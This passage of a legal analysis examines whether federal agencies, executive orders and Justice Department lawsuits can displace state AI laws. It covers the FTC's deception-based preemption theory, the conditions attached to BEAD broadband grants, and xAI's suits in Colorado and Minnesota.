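Suppose a software company sells employers in Denver a tool that ranks job applicants. The company trained the tool on past hiring decisions, and tests show that it ranks applicants over fifty well below younger ones with the same qualifications. To avoid liability under Colorado's new act, the company adjusts the tool until the gap closes. The company still promises employers the best candidates in its advertisements.

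Whether this deceives anyone depends first on what the adjustment did. If the managers who made the past decisions preferred young people, the original rankings copied that preference, and the adjusted rankings probably predict job performance better. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, expects Colorado to defend its approach this way. The Digital Chamber, a trade group, gave the FTC a similar example from facial recognition. According to Beaudet, developers have to fine-tune these systems to work equally well on black and white faces.

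The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), which filed the main state comment for 21 jurisdictions, goes further and denies that adjustments made to comply with discrimination law reduce accuracy at all. That claim is too sweeping. A trait that predicts performance may be less common in one group, and a tool that gives the trait less weight for that reason will predict somewhat less accurately. An employer who paid for the most accurate ranking would not have received it, and the FTC could argue that the employer was deceived.

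The attorneys general answer that case better by arguing that customers expect the products they buy to comply with the law. A tool sold for lawful screening could therefore be deceptive if it rejects older applicants. In 2023 a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle a federal suit over software that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age, and an employer would want to know if a hiring tool carried that risk.

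Even if the employer did expect an unadjusted ranking, Colorado does not require the software company to hide the adjustment. The company can obey both laws by adjusting the tool and prominently telling employers that it has done so. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, considers this decisive in his *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). He agrees with the FTC that AI companies are not exempt from Section 5 and that fine print does not cure a misleading advertisement. But he points out that a company is liable for the mismatch between its claims and its product, whatever design it chose. Because the FTC itself allows companies to avoid deception through disclosure, the claim that nobody could comply with both laws fails.

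A state law would create a real conflict if it forbade the company from telling employers about the adjustment, or required it to advertise the tool as unadjusted. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also comply with Section 5.

### Does Colorado obstruct the FTC's work?

The FTC is left with the other form of conflict preemption, in which a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one. Moriarty infers that the agency means to rely on this form because it cites *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that federal regulation of natural gas companies displaced a Michigan law. The precedent is a poor fit, as ICLE observes, because the Natural Gas Act set up a comprehensive scheme that left states no room to regulate in its field. Section 5, by contrast, is a single broad prohibition that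 coexists with consumer protection laws in every state.

Arnold & Porter outline the FTC's best argument, which is that a law like Colorado's pressures developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, making hidden distortion more likely. The argument has some merit. A general-purpose model answers questions on every subject, and its developer could not easily explain how a legal precaution had affected each answer. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep quiet about anything that makes a product sound less accurate.

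But Section 5 is meant to stop deception, and Colorado's law does not prevent the FTC from suing a company that makes no disclosure. The company could not use the state law as a defense. In *Spiegel v. FTC* (1976), a federal appeals court held that the FTC could find it unfair for a catalog retailer to sue distant customers in Illinois courts, even if Illinois law allowed the suits. Sayyed adds that the burden of making a disclosure is not an obstacle to federal policy. The FTC also has no binding rule on AI whose deliberate balance Colorado could upset.

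The presumption against preemption also helps Colorado more here than it helped the states against the FCC, because this dispute is about whether a particular state law conflicts with federal law, not how far the agency's authority reaches. A federal court in Texas held in *Kellogg v. Mattox* (1991) that state laws on deceptive practices are valid unless they conflict with federal law so directly that the two cannot stand together. The court noted that the FTC had encouraged states to pass such laws because the agency could not police the whole market.

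The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, may share some of these doubts. According to Moriarty, Ferguson called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty thinks the proposal shows Ferguson's reluctance. The FTC wrote that state law is preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", but did not say outright that Colorado's act conflicts with one.

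### Opponents of Colorado's law who reject the theory

Several organizations that want state AI laws preempted do not think Section 5 can preempt them. Their doubts are more telling than objections from consumer groups and Democratic attorneys general, who were always likely to oppose the FTC.

ICLE agrees that a patchwork of state rules could harm consumers and competition, but finds that no form of implied preemption applies. The Cato Institute attacks Colorado's new act as a violation of free speech, yet questions whether Section 5 is "an appropriate tool" for overriding it. Cato suggests that the administration could instead invoke the constitutional limits on state laws that burden interstate commerce. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, say that Colorado has overstepped and that no state should regulate the design of AI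 models. They believe the FTC has some power to act against state restraints on commerce, but that Congress must decide how to balance federal and state authority.

These groups also fear that the FTC would police the opinions chatbots express. They argue that a developer that gives its model a political slant is exercising a First Amendment right, and that the government cannot call the result deceptive just because it dislikes the slant. The digital rights group EFF (2026), in a comment with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, argues that the FTC would decide which outputs are accurate enough. The FTC can reply that it is regulating commercial claims about a product, which the First Amendment does not protect if they mislead. Moriarty also reads the proposal this way, as allowing a company to build a chatbot with any politics it likes as long as it doesn't promise customers something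 else.

The FTC's defense then depends on what companies have promised, and the evidence on that is thin. Sayyed considers slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" to be puffery, a vague boast that consumers don't take literally. He notes that the FTC's 1983 policy on deception requires surveys or similar evidence when an implied claim is not clear from the advertisement itself. The 90% figure is evidence that people rely on AI answers, but not of what they believe about the goals of training. ICLE adds that the major providers warn users to expect mistakes. That objection is weaker, because a warning about errors doesn't disclose that the company has steered the system on purpose.

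Sayyed also accuses the FTC of applying its principle selectively. A model also departs from the user's goal when it refuses a request on security grounds without having disclosed that it would. The FTC exempts such limits without explaining why users should expect them but not precautions against discrimination. This matters for preemption because taking a precaution that reasonable customers already expect does not deceive them, so there is no conflict with Colorado's law.

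The nearest thing to support for the FTC seems to have come from two technology trade associations. NetChoice endorsed the president's AI agenda and offered its comments to bolster it. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) shares the goal of ending the patchwork of state laws. But it observed that the proposal "addresses preemption for a limited set of state laws", and it wants the FTC to ask Congress for broader and express preemption. Neither group, in arguing for national rules, shows a conflict between Colorado's act and Section 5.

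### What weight would a court give the statement?

The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final policy statement could not displace a state law, as the attorneys general and EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argue.

The administration can reply that the Act itself preempts certain state laws and the FTC's statement only describes that result. Zweifel-Keegan observes in *A view from DC*, written soon after Trump signed the order, that the FTC was apparently asked only to explain how the Act already preempts those laws. That position is coherent, but it leaves the whole matter to the judge. If Colorado sued a developer under its new act and the developer raised Section 5 as a defense, the court would interpret Section 5 for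 itself and give the FTC's view only *Skidmore* weight.

In March, TechFreedom, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, told the FTC how it might get more deference from courts. Its *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026) says that public comment counts as evidence that an agency has considered a question thoroughly. In *Miller v. Herman* (2010), a federal appeals court gave FTC interpretations "a reasonably high degree of deference" partly because the agency had sought comments when it did not have to. The FTC has now done so for its AI proposal too, which improves its position somewhat. Answering the objections seriously in the final version would improve it further.

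How much weight a court gives the FTC's view would still depend on the subject. The FTC has long experience of how advertising misleads people, and a judge might respect its view that buyers of a hiring tool expect an unadjusted ranking if it produced evidence of this. A court would be as skeptical of its view on whether federal law displaces Colorado's as the Supreme Court was of the FDA's view in *Wyeth*. The FTC also has a short record on AI. In March, TechFreedom counted only thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI on the agency's website, and none appeared to have ended in a ruling on the merits. Earlier FTC policy statements summarized settled law, but there is no settled law on AI yet.

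The statement could still influence companies without any court's approval. EPIC complains that the FTC is discouraging companies from obeying state law by threatening to sue those that do. Ferguson himself objected to this kind of pressure when he dissented from a 2024 statement on franchise contracts, writing that agencies go too far when they announce "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement". But the threat is limited, because a developer can remove most of the risk by disclosing what it has done. Sayyed recommends that the FTC delete its preemption argument and say only that compliance with state law does not excuse deception. *Spiegel* supports that narrower claim, which would leave Colorado's act fully in force.

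### What a binding rule could do

The FTC could preempt some state laws if it adopted a trade regulation rule, which has the force of law. Under the procedure Congress set, the FTC must publish an advance notice and then a proposed rule, take comments on both, analyze the economic effects and usually hold hearings on disputed facts. It must also show that the deceptive practice is "prevalent", either from its own past orders or from evidence of a widespread pattern. Zweifel-Keegan estimates that the process usually takes about seven years. Sayyed notes that the proposal's main evidence of secret ideological training is a single news story about remarks by an AI company's employee.

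Two decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. show how far such a rule could reach. In the 1980s the FTC banned several harsh terms in consumer loans, including some that state laws expressly allowed. The rule overrode state law only where the two directly conflicted, and the court upheld it against a challenge by lenders in *American Financial Services Association v. FTC* (1985). In *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), the court struck down a rule that declared certain state restrictions on optometrists to be unfair practices. Section 5 applies to "persons, partnerships, or corporations", and the court held that a state acting as a sovereign is not a person under the Act. The FTC could therefore make rules for the company that sells the hiring tool, but it could not declare Colorado's act a deceptive practice.

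Even a valid rule might not help the administration much. If the FTC required developers to disclose their adjustments, they could still comply with Colorado's act. To override the act, the FTC would have to forbid the adjustment even when developers disclosed it to every customer, and it cannot do that under a ban on deception. It would instead have to call the adjustment unfair and prove that it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An employer in Denver might argue that it cannot avoid the adjustment, since every vendor there is subject to the same state law. But the FTC would still have to show that a slightly less accurate ranking does more harm than the discrimination it prevents. The FTC took no position on unfairness in its proposal.

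## The President, Commerce and the Justice Department: orders, grant money and lawsuits

An agency needs authority from Congress to displace state law, and the President needs it from Congress or the Constitution. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, had never learned that a treaty entitled him to contact his consulate after his arrest. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his conviction and those of about fifty other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then declared in a memorandum that state courts would carry out the ruling. Texas refused because its own rules barred Medellín from raising the issue so late. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, holding that the President could not make the ruling binding domestic law on his own. Bush had a better claim than Trump has on AI, since he was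 trying to honor a treaty in a field where presidents have constitutional powers of their own.

An executive order can override state law if a statute authorizes it. In *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974), nonmembers of a postal union in Virginia won damages under state libel law after the union's newsletter called them "scabs". The Supreme Court threw out the awards because an executive order on labor relations in the federal workforce protected the union's speech, and Congress had authorized the President to regulate that workforce.

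The nearest equivalent for AI may be the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information from industry. Bullock notes that under President Biden the Commerce Department tried to use that power to require reports from developers of the most advanced models. Trump did not invoke the Act in Executive Order 14365. Even if he had, a company could report to the federal government and still publish the safety framework that California requires.

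The order does not itself preempt any state law, so its defenders need only show that each official may lawfully do what Trump asked, not that Trump could override state law.

### The Commerce Department's missing list

Trump gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to publish its list of "onerous" state AI laws. It had not done so by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*, and does not appear to have done so by early December. The rules tying broadband money to state AI laws were due the same day and were also missing.

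The list would have no legal effect of its own. A state could keep enforcing a law after Commerce listed it, and a judge would not have to defer to the label "onerous". But the FCC's disclosure proceeding and the broadband condition both depend on the list.

Colorado's 2024 act was the obvious target because it was the only state law the order criticized by name. A draft leaked in November 2025 had also criticized California's SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion", but Trump signed a version without those passages. Bullock concluded that SB 53 was still a probable target, though no longer a virtually certain one.

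### Can Commerce withhold broadband money?

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the BEAD program, divided the money among 56 states and territories in 2023. Two years later it rewrote the program's rules and withdrew its approval of states' plans to spend the money on anything besides building networks. More than $21 billion could be left over for these "non-deployment" uses. Trump told Commerce to deny this money to states on the list "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

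The funding condition pressures states but doesn't preempt their AI laws, because a state that gives up the money keeps its law. The administration therefore needs authority to attach the condition, but not authority over AI. It argues that the condition serves the BEAD program. According to the order, fragmented state AI rules threaten networks built with BEAD money and the growth of the AI applications that depend on them.

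The administration's best argument, however, is that courts can barely review NTIA's decisions. Under 47 U.S.C. § 1702(n), a court hearing a challenge under the BEAD statute must uphold NTIA's decision unless it resulted from corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. Section 1702(o) exempts the program from the Administrative Procedure Act, so states could not challenge a decision as arbitrary under that act. The exemption also means that the provision on which the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* does not apply.

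States could try to avoid both limits by arguing that NTIA acted outside the statute, so their suit does not arise under it. Courts accept this argument only in narrow circumstances. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that such claims rarely succeed and that the agency must have violated a specific statutory prohibition.

If a court reached the merits, the states would have the better reading of the statute. Congress set a formula for dividing the money, and Bullock finds nothing in the law that lets NTIA withhold it for goals unrelated to broadband. He finds the administration's link between AI rules and broadband hard to take seriously, because requiring AI companies to publish information would hardly affect anyone laying cable. Congress considered a similar condition in 2025, but the final drafts of the Senate's moratorium put BEAD money at risk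 only for states that accepted part of an extra $500 million, and the Senate removed even that condition. Trump's version would apply to every listed state and offer nothing in return.

The states' other argument rests on the Spending Clause, the part of the Constitution under which Congress attaches conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court said states must be able to see a condition clearly before they accept the money, and the condition should relate to the purpose of the grant. Drunk driving is obviously connected to highways, but a law about discriminatory hiring software has very little to do with rural broadband. No state could have foreseen the condition when NTIA divided the money in 2023.

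States may also argue that the threat is coercive, but that argument is weaker. In 2012 the Court found coercion when Congress threatened to take all of a state's existing Medicaid money, more than a tenth of a typical state budget. The leftover BEAD money is a one-time grant that a large state could do without.

A recent case on transport grants gives some idea of how a court might rule. In 2025 the Department of Transportation required every state that received its grants to help enforce federal immigration law. That November, the federal district court in Rhode Island ruled that the condition exceeded the department's authority under the grant statutes, was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, and violated the Spending Clause.

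A district court's ruling does not bind other judges, and Bullock cautioned at the time that a higher court might disagree. Only part of the ruling's reasoning would carry over to a case against NTIA. The first reason would be harder to argue because of § 1702(n), and the second would be unavailable. The Spending Clause reason would carry over best, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress made that clear.

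### What NTIA has done with the money

NTIA does not appear to have imposed any AI condition by early December 2026. By September 3, it had approved the construction plans of all 56 states and territories. That day, it announced that some of the remaining $21 billion would pay for a new round of construction to reach homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. A day later, it said that further guidance on other uses was not imminent (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

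*Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported on September 30 that six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, had pressed Commerce to release the guidance. In November NTIA sent the states lists of places that might qualify for the new round. State offices would have about three months to handle challenges to the lists, according to *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026). Any money spent on the new round reduces the amount that Trump wanted to use against state AI laws, because his condition applies only to money not spent on construction.

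Delay can also pressure states, because a state considering an AI bill doesn't know whether the bill would cost it broadband money and could wait years for a court to decide. The pressure is greatest on the states least likely to defy Trump. During the 2025 moratorium debate, the conservative commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry pointed out that small, rural, conservative states need BEAD money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it and keep enforcing their laws.

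Trump set no deadline for the agencies' review of their discretionary grants. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and more than a quarter of that is discretionary. Some grant statutes may let an agency refuse money for almost any reason, and a few grants may have a real connection to AI policy. The administration's position would be stronger for those grants than it is for BEAD. Most grants have no such connection, and states could bring the same three claims that succeeded in Rhode Island.

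### The Justice Department's suits

The Justice Department can sue a state without relying on an agency rule. Attorney General Pam Bondi launched its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. The Attorney General chairs it, and Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* lists among its members the Solicitor General's office, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. The task force can argue that existing federal law preempts a state AI law, but it has few federal AI rules to cite. Bullock adds that companies could have brought such suits themselves, but as far as he knew none had done so against the best-known state AI laws by December 2025.

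Its other main theory is the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has passed no law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made this argument against state AI laws in September 2025, relying on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court stopped Arizona from requiring a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state. Under *Pike*, a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Developers usually build one model for the whole country, so one state's rules can affect what customers in other states receive.

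Pork producers made much the same argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) and lost. The Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs born to tightly confined sows, although nearly all of the pork eaten in the state comes from elsewhere. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the clause mainly bars states from discriminating in favor of local business, and even critics of state AI laws generally concede that those laws don't do that.

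*Ross* left the administration some room to challenge state AI laws, because six justices preserved the *Pike* test and four would have let the pork producers continue their suit. But the Court in *Pike* said it was not dealing with a safety law, and Arizona's only interest was its growers' reputation. To strike down SB 53 or New York's similar law under that test, a judge would have to find the burden on developers clearly excessive compared with the benefit of publishing safety plans. Bullock thinks federal judges are unlikely to overrule a legislature on that question.

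### Colorado and Minnesota

The first test came in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026 to block the state's 2024 AI act before it took effect. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the act violated the First Amendment, the dormant commerce clause, and the guarantees of due process and equal protection.

Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side, the first time the federal government had gone to court against a state AI law. It argued that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint did not mention effects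 on other states.

The equal protection claim does not depend on any action by the FCC, the FTC or Commerce. If it succeeded, a court would strike down Colorado's act as unconstitutional, whatever the administration's AI policy was. Because the claim rests on the Constitution and not on AI policy, it would be of little use against most other state AI laws. SB 53, for example, does not treat people differently by race or sex.

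xAI obtained temporary protection without a ruling on the merits. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause because the legislature was about to rewrite the act, and a magistrate judge agreed on April 27. Under his order, xAI would wait to seek an injunction until Colorado had finished its rules for the act or its replacement. The state would not penalize violations that occurred before the court ruled on that request or in the two weeks after, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

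Colorado replaced the act in May. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new version drops many of the provisions the suit challenges, which may make some or all of the claims moot. The suit probably gave legislators another reason to act, but they were already considering a rewrite, and state leaders had asked for a delay as early as May 2025.

xAI has had more success in Minnesota, again without a preemption claim. The state banned tools that generate realistic nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the First Amendment as its only legal theory. In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting the company, which let it give its view without becoming a party, according to Raw Story's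 *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The trial judge refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the ban became law. He did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional.

On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the ban on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The same court decided *Lange*, which makes it the court most likely to accept the argument that a federal choice not to regulate overrides a state AI law, but xAI did not make that argument.

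### Asking Congress for a statute

The administration has meanwhile gone back to Congress. On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that Trump had ordered. It calls for a uniform national AI policy that preempts state laws. Axios describes the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. Trump had ruled out proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, but he put no such limit on the task force or the grant conditions.

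In June two House members, one from each party, released a more detailed draft bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Under such a statute, Congress itself would displace laws like SB 53, regardless of what the Communications Act of 1934 allows.

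States can argue that these requests are an admission that the FCC and the FTC cannot already override state AI laws. The requests are limited evidence of that, because an administration may believe it has a power and still want a statute, which is harder to challenge in court and harder for the next president to reverse. The framework would also displace far more than the agencies have claimed they can, since the FTC's theory covers only laws that require companies to deceive their customers. The Supreme Court warned in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that proposals Congress did not adopt are a "particularly dangerous" basis for interpreting an older law. State attorneys general from both parties, 26 in all, also urged Congress in September to regulate AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans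 from unchecked AI* (2026), and nobody takes that as a concession that states cannot regulate AI themselves.

The requests help the states under the major questions doctrine, because an agency's lawyers will find it awkward to call its authorization clear while the White House asks Congress to supply it. It is also revealing that the Justice Department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, rather than the Communications Act or the FTC Act, when it asked a judge to strike down Colorado's AI law, though neither the FCC nor the FTC had acted by then.
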